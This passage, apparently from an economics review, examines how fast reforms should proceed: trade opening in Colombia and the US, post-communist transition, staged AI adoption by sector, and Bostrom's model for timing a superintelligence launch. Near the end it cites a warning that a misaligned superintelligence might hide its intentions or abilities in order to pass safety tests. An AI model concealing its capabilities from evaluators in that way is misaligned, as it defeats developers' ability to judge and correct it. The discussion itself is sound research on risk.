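The calculation also leaves out the government's reason for hurrying. On the same equal weighting, the reform raised average welfare by about 1.9 percent, while the gradual path could add at most 0.07 percent through its effect on displaced workers. If going slowly had raised the chance of losing the whole reform by 4 percentage points, that risk would have cancelled the benefit, even if the slower pace did not harm other workers. Gaviria's government may therefore have been right to rush, although displaced workers would have needed compensation in some other form.

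### Which adjustment costs justify delay

Mussa (1984), in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, argues that the expense of retraining workers and re-equipping factories is not in itself a general reason to open an economy slowly. The people who pay for these changes can take the expense into account when they decide when to make them. Delay is justified only if something distorts that decision, and some distortions are reasons to open faster. For example, if workers stay in protected industries because they expect the government to bring tariffs back, a more abrupt cut could help them.

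Mussa finds one general reason for gradual opening, which is concern about the income that people in protected industries lose. Lehr and Restrepo's calculation rests on the same concern. Unemployment could favour either fast or gradual opening, depending on how the pace at which workers move between industries responds when more people are out of work. If that pace barely rises, as in a crowded retraining system, spreading job losses over time helps.

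Firms have to adjust too. *Firm Restructuring and the Optimal Speed of Trade Reform* (1997) shows that high short-term restructuring costs can justify opening all at once, and that gradual opening can be better when the long term matters more. These results contradict economists' common assumption that gradual reform is better in the short term and rapid reform in the long term. They also mean that a government cannot conclude it should go slowly just because adjustment will be painful.

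### Chinese imports in the United States

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 2 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2007. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues used Social Security records to follow American workers from 1992 to 2007, grouping them by the industry they had worked in before the surge. To separate China's growing productivity from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

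Over those 16 years, a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports earned less in total than one at the 25th percentile. The difference was 46 percent of a year's initial pay. Highly paid workers changed employers with little loss of earnings and often left manufacturing. Low-paid workers mostly moved to other factories, where they again faced competition from Chinese imports.

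A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), covers the period to 2019. It finds that the areas most exposed to Chinese imports more than regained their lost jobs after 2010, but that the exposed workers on average did not recover. Almost all the new jobs went to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, often in low-paid services such as shops, restaurants and care. Former factory workers mostly stayed where they were. A government that tracked only local employment would have thought the transition was over while many of the people harmed by import competition were still worse off.

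Lehr and Restrepo infer a reallocation rate of 1.8 percent a year from the earlier earnings data. They estimate that disrupted workers lost 9.5 to 12 percent of lifetime consumption to Chinese competition. These workers were only 1.6 percent of the workforce, because imports replaced just some of the products in each industry. The best import tax is 5 to 10 percent over 1991–2000 and then declines, reaching 1 percent by 2005 in the scenario with the fastest phase-out. It also varies widely between industries. In the most cautious scenario, the tax in 2000 is 8.5 percent on leather goods but less than 1 percent on plastics.

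The tax would have reduced the loss by only 1 to 3 percentage points, leaving most of it in place. American and Chinese versions of a product are close substitutes, so a higher tax would push many buyers away from the cheaper product while raising wages only a little. Routine office work is harder to substitute, so an automation tax there raises wages more for the same distortion.

| Lehr and Restrepo's estimates | Routine jobs, US | Chinese imports, US | Tariff cuts, Colombia |
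|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted workers, share of workforce | 28% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Reallocation rate per year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Their loss without a gradual policy | 1–3% | 9.5–12% | 10–12% |
| Gain to other workers | 8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Loss avoided by the best policy | 2–4 points | 1–3 points | 1–2 points |
| Cost of that policy to other workers | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

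Compensation would have helped disrupted workers more than extra time to adjust. By these figures, other Americans gained three to four times as much in total as disrupted workers lost, so transferring a quarter to a third of those gains would have covered the workers' losses. As described earlier, Trade Adjustment Assistance provided almost none of that compensation.

Tariffs imposed long after trade opens are a poor remedy for regional joblessness. Autor and colleagues reviewed recent research and found little support for using them this way. Once the factories have closed, a tariff raises prices for everyone and helps few of the workers who were hurt.

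### The case for reforming everything at once

After 1989, the governments of Central and Eastern Europe had to free prices, end subsidies, privatise state firms and build courts, banks and tax authorities, without a theory of how to do it. Grigoriadis says in a lecture on the period that the outcome could have resembled West Germany's post-war economic miracle, the Weimar Republic or Yugoslavia.

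The main economic argument for doing everything at once is that each reform works better when the others are in place. If a government frees prices while state firms can still count on subsidies, managers have little reason to cut costs. If it privatises firms while prices are still controlled, the new owners respond to the wrong prices. A half-finished reform could therefore do worse than either the old system or the new one.

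The political argument for speed is that support for painful change may not last. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that voters can reject a reform that most of them would later want to keep. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters know they will gain 5 each. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 5 and 40 will lose 5, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the 60 expects to lose 1.67, so they all vote against the reform and it fails. If the government had introduced it anyway, 60 people would have gained and voted to keep it. A new government that has the public's trust only briefly therefore has reason to act quickly, and rapid changes can also constrain the next government.

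### The case for going step by step

Gradual reform lets people learn before they commit. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, model a government that chooses the speed and order of reforms without knowing how well they will work or who will benefit. They find that gradual packages can be easier to start.

For example, suppose that a successful reform is worth 10 and that reversing a complete reform after it fails means a loss of 6. The government could instead begin with a stage that reveals whether the rest will work. Success would be worth only 9 because of the delay, but reversing the first stage would mean a loss of just 2.

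| Chance of success | Expected value, all at once | Expected value, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 8.4 | 7.9 |

At a 35 percent chance of success, voters would reject the full reform but accept the first stage. Reforming all at once is better only if the chance of success exceeds 80 percent. The result depends on the first stage being informative, since a stage that reveals nothing only adds delay.

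Dewatripont and Roland also argue that a government should order its reforms so that each creates supporters for the next. China, for instance, began with farming, where households soon earned more. Gradual reform can also encourage investment, because firms have less to gain from waiting to see what happens. The working-paper version adds that this investment can make a reform harder to reverse. Rapid and gradual strategies thus both try to make reform permanent, the first through the cost of undoing it and the second through the people who come to depend on it. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* states this shared aim explicitly.

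The cost of compensating workers is another reason to proceed in stages. In Dewatripont and Roland (1991), *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy*, workers know how good their outside options are but the government does not. To get everyone to leave a failing industry at once, the government has to offer each worker enough to persuade the one with the worst prospects. When these payments strain the budget too much, partial reform is better, and a government that cannot commit to future policy ends up reforming gradually.

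But governments can also use staged reform against voters. Dewatripont and Roland show that a government in control of the agenda can win majority approval for a plan that harms most people over time. It threatens to form a different majority in the next round, which could leave those who refuse now with a worse deal. Automating one occupation at a time could work the same way, with a majority agreeing to each step even though most workers lose by the end.

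### Why the results are disputed

Poland freed most prices and opened its economy to trade in January 1990, and its output was back to its 1989 level by about 1996. Russia freed most prices in January 1992, and its output fell by roughly 40 percent before a lasting recovery began in 1999. China reformed in stages from 1978 and grew by 9 to 10 percent a year for three decades. Poland's record supports fast reform and China's supports gradual reform, while advocates of either approach can cite Russia as a case of reform done badly.

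These countries differed in much more than the speed of reform. Most Chinese workers were farmers who could move into new industries, and the Communist Party kept control of the state. Russia lost its trading partners, its common currency area and much of its administrative capacity as the Soviet Union broke up. The labels "fast" and "gradual" are also unreliable, since Poland freed prices overnight but took many years to privatise its large state firms.

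A government may also reform faster because its economy is doing well, so cause and effect can run both ways. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of the economic reform*, address this by running simulations both with the pace of reform fixed and with reform determined within the model. *Gradualism versus Big Bang* uses estimates from transition countries to simulate growth under the two strategies. It finds that even a fairly small chance of having to reverse a reform favours gradualism.

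That differs from the Colombian calculation, in which a small risk of reversal favoured speed, because the reversals have different causes. A government that is unsure which reforms are right may have to undo mistakes, and small steps are easier to undo. But if it knows which reforms it wants and fears that opponents will block them, a long schedule gives those opponents more time.

China also protected people who would have lost from reform, without having to identify them. State firms still had to deliver planned quotas at planned prices, but they could sell anything beyond the quota at market prices. People who relied on cheap planned supplies kept them, while market prices guided additional production. The system also allowed corruption, because officials could buy at the planned price and resell at the higher market price.

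### How far these cases apply to AI

The slow movement of workers is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Reallocation rates of 1.8 to 3 percent a year come from two countries and three kinds of shock, although the Colombian figure is weak. AI could make movement even slower. Low-paid American factory workers kept moving into jobs that imports then threatened. If AI improves in many fields at once, much better-paid workers could also keep moving into jobs that it then threatens.

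Trade shocks are less informative about the choice between taxes and broad transfers because they hit only a few percent of workers. Broad transfers are much better targeted when a shock hits most workers.

A government cutting tariffs also knows what tariff level it is aiming for. Colombia's target was 13 percent, and foreign goods already existed at known prices. Nobody knows the end point of the transition to transformative AI, which strengthens the case for learning in stages. However, an early stage may reveal little about systems much more capable than those in use at the time.

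Replacing workers with AI is also harder to reverse than cutting a tariff, which a government can restore in a day. Once firms have dismissed a profession's members and stopped training new ones, a government cannot easily rebuild it. This makes small first steps more valuable. Colombia moved quickly for fear that opponents would block the change if they had time. That concern is less relevant to AI adoption, because firms have their own reasons to continue.

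That fear applies more to the taxes and transfers that would compensate displaced workers, because the winners from AI may grow powerful enough to block them. A government could therefore reasonably legislate compensation quickly and allow AI into the most exposed occupations gradually. It could also borrow from China's approach by guaranteeing current employees' pay while firms use AI for new work, although this would not help young people who have not yet been hired.

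## Releasing AI sector by sector while its harms are learned

One way to introduce AI in stages is to allow it into some sectors before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that evidence of harm builds up over time, no matter how few sectors use the technology, and concludes that adoption should start small and typically accelerate. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that people discover many harms only by using AI, so waiting can delay the evidence along with the benefits.

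The main concern on both sides is damage to society at large, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. Such damage would still be a reason for delay even if every displaced worker immediately found a new job.

### A technology that may turn out to be harmful

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with an old technology, whose quality Q_O grows at rate g_O. Any sector can switch to a new technology, whose quality Q_N grows at a faster rate, g_N. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, each sector using it from then on suffers damage equal to δ times what it produces with the new technology, where δ varies between sectors.

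After a disaster, a sector returns to the old technology if it can, but with probability η it is stuck with the new one for good. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to withdraw language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes how light-water reactors became standard in civilian nuclear power because nuclear submarines had used them, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer.

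Let p be the probability that a disaster lies ahead, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. Every year without a disaster is good news, so p falls:

dp/dt = −λ·p·(1 − p)

Acemoglu and Lensman start p at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. With λ at 5 percent, p falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40.

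### The gain from waiting and the output forgone

If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > p·λ·η × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

where ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the cost of being stuck. That cost consists of the old output the sector can no longer go back to, plus any damage beyond what the new technology still produces. Dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of a yearly amount that grows at rate g for ever.

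In an illustrative sector, δ is 3 and output with the old technology is scaled to 100 in whichever year the decision is made. The other values come from Acemoglu and Lensman. The discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck. The new technology starts level with the old one and grows by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year.

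| Illustration | Output forgone by waiting a year | Chance of disaster and being stuck | Cost of being stuck | Expected loss avoided by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% growth, year 20 | 13 | 0.21% | 21,100 | 44 |
| 2.6% growth, year 40 | 27 | 0.08% | 23,200 | 19 |
| 3.8% growth, year 40 | 105 | 0.08% | 210,400 | 172 |

With 2.6 percent growth, the sector should still wait in year 20, because waiting would give up 13 units of output but avoid an expected loss of 44. By year 40, the output given up by waiting exceeds the expected loss avoided. The best time to switch is about year 35.

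### Why adoption accelerates, and why faster growth can slow it

Acemoglu and Lensman spread the sectors evenly between δ = 1 and δ = 5. If no disaster has happened, their rule gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Year | Probability of disaster ahead | Share of sectors, 2.6% growth | Share of sectors, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
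| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption accelerates because expected damage is proportional to both p and δ. Each time p halves, the rule can admit sectors with roughly twice as much damage in excess of their output, so equal percentage falls in p open up larger and larger groups of sectors. This result depends on how sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that if all sectors have the same δ and differ only in how well the technology suits them, learning favours a path on which adoption slows down.

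The technology that grows faster enters its first sectors sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it soon produces much more than the old technology. But from about year 22 onwards, it should be in fewer sectors than the slower-growing one. As the bottom row of the illustration shows, this is because waiting a year forgoes only that year's extra output, while a stuck sector suffers growing damage for ever. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of that damage is 71 times its first-year amount if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent.

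Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the feared harms of AI grow with its capabilities, since a system that writes better can also produce more persuasive disinformation. If damage stayed constant as the technology improved, faster growth would justify faster adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

The assumption that stuck sectors can never return to the old technology matters just as much. If they could return after 20 years, then with the same parameters every sector would switch by about year 25 at 2.6 percent growth, and by about year 15 at 3.8 percent. Faster growth would then mean faster adoption, even though damage still grew with the technology.

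This calibration also implies that if every sector had switched before a disaster, total damage would exceed the economy's entire output. Damage that large fits the collapse of a democracy better than a wave of online fraud. The formula works only if the new technology's growth rate is below the discount rate. If growth continued at 15 percent a year, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, present values would be infinite at a 4 percent discount rate, and the model could not rank pathways.

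### Why firms switch too early and a uniform tax falls short

A firm deciding when to switch makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it would bear itself. A social media company, for instance, might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms bear the square root of δ, so they count all of the damage where δ is 1 but less than half where it is 5. With 2.6 percent growth, every sector then switches by about year 31, instead of year 43 on the best path. With 3.8 percent growth, they finish by year 40 instead of year 59.

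The government can correct this by taxing the technology's use in each sector at a rate that matches the expected damage firms ignore. For the sector in the illustration, with 2.6 percent growth, the tax would be 19 percent of the sector's output from the new technology in year 20 and 7 percent in year 40. The tax eventually falls to zero only if society learns about the technology faster than the technology improves (λ > g_N). If the technology improves faster, the growing damage outweighs the growing confidence.

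A single tax rate for all sectors can delay the switch to AI but cannot change its order, because the firms that bear the least damage always switch first. For example, a tutoring service might cause damage of 1.5 times its output and bear 1.4 times its output itself, while a social network might cause 4.5 times and bear only 1.1. With 2.6 percent growth, the tutoring service should switch in year 24 and the social network in year 41. Without a tax, the social network switches first, in year 20, and the tutoring service follows in year 23. Any uniform tax that delays the social network until year 41 delays the tutoring service even longer.

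The working-paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) shows that if the order is completely reversed in this way across the economy, the best uniform tax keeps every sector from adopting the technology until a certain date, then lets them all adopt it at once.

Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low social damage may switch whenever they like and the rest must wait until a set date. In the example, barring only the social network until year 41 would leave the tutoring service free to switch in year 23, close to its best date. They prove that when firms bear only part of the damage, some sandbox is always better than leaving them alone.

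The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, but not the exact damage in each. The EU's AI Act already makes a similar distinction by treating uses in critical infrastructure, worker management and law enforcement as high-risk. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest updating such categories as AI improves and people learn more about its risks.

### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, learning about a technology's harms does not require anyone to adopt it. Gans calls this "lab learning". It works well for products that behave in the world much as they do in a test, such as medicines and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a trial might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess and so demotivates them, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years.

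He uses a two-period model in which the government chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period and can react to what it learns in the second. If AI is harmful, the probability of finding out equals the share of the economy that uses it in the first period.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. In the lab columns, testing would detect harm half the time. The table gives the best share of the economy to open to AI in the first period.

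| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 40 percent chance of harm, a government that could learn nothing would not adopt AI, since the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit of 1. If it can learn from use and reverse its decision, it should adopt AI everywhere. It expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it has a 60 percent chance of finding AI safe and gaining 1 in the second, an expected gain worth 0.54 today. With these values, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 49 percent.

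If adoption is irreversible, discovering that AI is harmful helps only the sectors that have not yet adopted it. Wider adoption makes harm more likely to be discovered but leaves fewer sectors to protect. Learning is most valuable when half of the economy has adopted AI, and the government chooses a share above or below half depending on whether it expects AI to be beneficial overall. The chance to learn therefore makes an optimistic government more cautious and can persuade a mildly pessimistic one to allow some adoption.

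Gans agrees that waiting can be best when harms can be learned about in the lab and adoption is irreversible. He disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where the evidence comes from, though they accept that early adoption might speed up learning. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, describes the case for a pause as a case for learning during it. A government that proposes to wait should therefore be able to name the tests it will run in the meantime.

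### Limited releases

A government can also learn about harms from AI's use without opening a whole sector to it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms early enough to limit them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out how the government should oversee such experiments when developers are more optimistic about the risks than the regulator.

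In their model, the regulator lets a developer release a risky system to a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws it depending on the results. They cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example. The first users provide the most information per person, so the best test is often much smaller than a full release. An unregulated developer would choose too large a test because it ignores most of the harm to others.

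Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes work poorly here. A tax on actual harm hardly deters an optimistic developer, who expects to pay little. A tax on expected harm would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then pretend to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users avoids both problems.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that holding firms liable for harm after it occurs often works better than bans in advance, because firms take possible harm into account without losing access to useful technology. The better approach depends largely on whether firms expect to pay for the damage. A company that could go bankrupt before covering it has less reason to be careful, which favours limits in advance for the most dangerous uses.

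Treating every year without a disaster as good news is also risky. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator that does not know how a developer learns about risk. If harm is rare and extreme, the absence of disasters can keep the developer just confident enough to continue when the regulator would want to stop. They recommend a hard limit on how far development or use can go, which the regulator raises only as its own evidence improves.

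### Which sectors go first and last

The case for delaying AI is strongest when its harms can be learned about without using it and adoption is hard to undo. The case for early use is strongest when both conditions are reversed. A government could apply this test to each sector separately, since the answer may differ between warehouse scheduling and policing.

Under Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, a sector like warehouse scheduling would adopt AI first, because mistakes there do limited damage and a firm can return to its old software. On Gans's assumptions, the first uses should also be chosen for what they reveal about later sectors. Years of harmless scheduling would provide little evidence about AI in policing, so he would have reason to support small, reversible trials in more sensitive sectors at the same time.

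The last sector to open would be one where AI could do severe damage that is hard to reverse, such as control of an electricity grid. Acemoglu and Lensman would keep AI out until the probability of disaster was low. But if evidence comes only from use, a ban with a fixed end date could expire before anyone had learned anything. In their example with 2.6 percent growth, if p stayed at 20 percent, their rule would never allow AI into a sector where δ was above 3.8. Only a contained trial could justify opening such a sector. If the trial itself would be irreversible, Gans's model can favour keeping AI out altogether.

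Making adoption easier to reverse helps under either view of learning. For the sector in the illustration, cutting the chance of being stuck from a half to a tenth would bring the best switching date forward from year 35 to year 16. Gans suggests funding alternative AI designs, so that users can switch if the leading one proves harmful. A hospital or grid operator could also keep its old systems working and retain enough staff trained to run them. This would use up some of the savings from AI, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than the new technology adds. In year 16, that gain is about 10 percent of the sector's old output.

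## Fast development followed by a pause before deployment

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that waits for safer AI gives up output. If AI could also cure diseases and slow ageing, some people would die during the wait whom it could have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how long people should be willing to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, if it might either extend their lives by centuries or kill everyone. He concludes that developers should usually develop superintelligence quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

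Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He objects to comparing it with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day, or 62 million a year. His calculations take a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later.

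### Launching now or never

People alive today can expect to live for about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, which gives about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, then launching now raises life expectancy as long as

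(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life also became twice as good, each year after the launch would count double, and the limit would be 98.6 percent for a life expectancy of 1,400 years and two thirds for one of 60 years.

The 97 percent limit on risk depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The limit then falls to 44 percent, or to 15 percent if a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years. Bostrom's calculation shows only whether a launch would raise life expectancy, and it leaves out the option of launching later. He does not present 97 percent as an acceptable risk.

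### When further waiting stops helping

Safety research can reduce the risk while people wait, but some of them die in the meantime. Let p be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and r the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy while

r·p > m₀·(1 − p) − m₁

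The left side is the yearly fall in the risk of a failed launch. The right side is the chance of dying first, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded, minus a small allowance for the life people enjoy while they wait. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, p* is 19 percent. The best wait is then eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and over nine years if it starts at 50 percent. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, p* rises to 69 percent, because waiting achieves little. If research halves the risk every year, p* is about 3 percent, but even a risk of 50 percent falls to that level in four years. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

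Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. The table shows the best wait for four combinations of initial risk and safety progress.

| Assumptions (each row adds one) | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 50% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 29.1 years |
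| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | None |
| Diminishing value of life years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting delays the launch because it reduces the value of the extra centuries much more than that of the next few decades. A better life after the launch brings the date forward, but only up to a point. Even if life became infinitely good, people facing a risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year should wait until it reached 34 percent, because until then waiting would improve their chance of living to enjoy it.

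Diminishing value means that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Few people, for example, would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Diminishing value therefore makes people more cautious, which delays the launch. Bostrom uses the formula that economists use for consumption, but with a curvature of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value length of life, which is far below the 1 to 3 common for consumption.

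A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how much life improves after the launch. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is no better after the launch. If life becomes twice as good, the wait shortens from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

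### How many people die while waiting

The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40 a year would mean more than 200 million deaths annually, over three times the actual number. Real death rates are low for most of life and then rise steeply, so people can have 40 years left on average even though only about 0.75 percent of them die each year.

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate in the formula lowers p* from 19 to 6 percent. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years. The change is smaller if people discount the future at 3 percent and expect life to become twice as good. In that case, for a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait grows from 6.7 years to about 11.

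### Why speed comes before the pause

So far, safety has improved at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes technically possible. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know which design will matter. Afterwards, they can test the actual system, watch how it fails as they gradually increase its abilities, and use it to help with safety research. Progress then slows as they solve the easier problems.

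In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. An initial risk of 50 percent would fall to 35 percent after about four months and 26 percent after 1.3 years, but it would still be 20 percent after 6.3 years.

The best pause tends to end when progress in reducing the risk slows. Launching is better than waiting only if the risk is below a threshold, p*. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, p* is 12 percent while the risk falls by 25 percent a year, and 37 percent once it falls by only 5 percent a year. A risk that starts at 50 percent is down to 26 percent after 1.3 years, which is too high to launch if rapid progress will continue but low enough if progress is about to slow. When diminishing value is added to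 the model, Bostrom finds that the best pause in this scenario is about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

This pattern also favours reaching AGI sooner. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, during which research would reduce the risk by 10 percent a year. A developer that faced a 20 percent risk and could build the system immediately should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. It would launch earlier and at a slightly lower risk (10.5 percent) than if it took the normal five years and launched without a pause (11.8 percent). If the initial risk were 80 percent, speeding up would not bring the best launch date forward.

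The fast route is better only if the pause happens. If a rival's progress forced the developer to launch as soon as the system was ready, the risk would be 20 percent instead of 11.8 percent. The rates of safety progress are also assumptions. In the model, safety improves rapidly during the pause even if the earlier work was rushed, but in practice researchers might need those five years to develop the methods they would apply to the finished system.

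### Letting tests set the date

A developer may not know how dangerous its system is. Bostrom models this uncertainty by giving the initial risk of catastrophe an equal chance of being any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, which average 50 percent. The developer tests the system each time research cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing the test equals the system's current risk.

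If AGI is available now and safety progress follows the scenario above, the first test takes place after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. Passing lowers the developer's risk estimate to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. In this scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the middle phase of research is faster, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected welfare improves in both cases because the developer can launch sooner if the system seems safe and wait longer if it seems dangerous, instead of committing to one date.

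The tests are useful only if dangerous systems tend to fail them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, may understand its situation well enough to hide its intentions or abilities. If such a system passed as often as a safe one, the developer would learn nothing from a pass. The developer must also be willing to delay a profitable launch if a system fails.

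### Who gains from an earlier launch

Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch because they are the most likely to die before a later one. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and death rates are constant, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten expected years left should accept a launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first person should wait about four months and the second almost 13 years. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes after a launch, so waiting would not at first reduce their life expectancy.

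Poor people lose less if a launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. At a discount rate of 3 percent, their best wait in the 50 percent case falls from 6.7 years to 4.1 if success would make their lives ten times as good instead of twice as good. They also tend to have fewer years left to live. Bostrom points out that the younger populations of poor countries narrow this gap but do not close it.

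Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off, many of whom are old, sick or poor. Bostrom therefore argues that the best date is earlier for a prioritarian than for a utilitarian who counts the same people. But how age affects the best date depends on how length of life counts in judging who is badly off.

| A person is better off with | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch date |
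|---|---|---|
| More years left to live | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, people around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A life of about 70 years, with little value in more | The young | Significantly later |

Bostrom rejects the view that people are better off for having lived longer already. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that lets them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

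The last view in the table, which he calls the "full cup", reverses the prioritarian argument. On this view, most of the benefit of living for centuries no longer counts, and the young are worse off because they may not reach 70. An early launch increases that risk, while people over 70 have little to lose. A 20-year-old who was sure of reaching 70 and valued only those 50 years would gain no years from a launch. Even if life became twice as good, they should accept a risk of at most 50 percent.

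Bostrom replies that long life looks unattractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the lives they have, but we cannot determine from it how much a 500th year would be worth.

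He also gives people priority according to how they would fare if nobody launched superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead look at how lives actually turn out. A child killed in a failed launch would then be among the worst off, so avoiding that outcome would get extra weight. This version of prioritarianism favours caution for the same reason that diminishing value does.

### People who have not been born

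The person-affecting calculation gives no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity died out. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reprogrammed the model to test what happens if people give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the launch delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from 19 to 6 percent, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

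A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer. Individual deaths would no longer count against waiting, but the chance of extinction from other causes would. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year before a launch and zero after a successful one, p* would be about 1 percent by the same formula. Starting from 20 percent, the planner would wait about 29 years.

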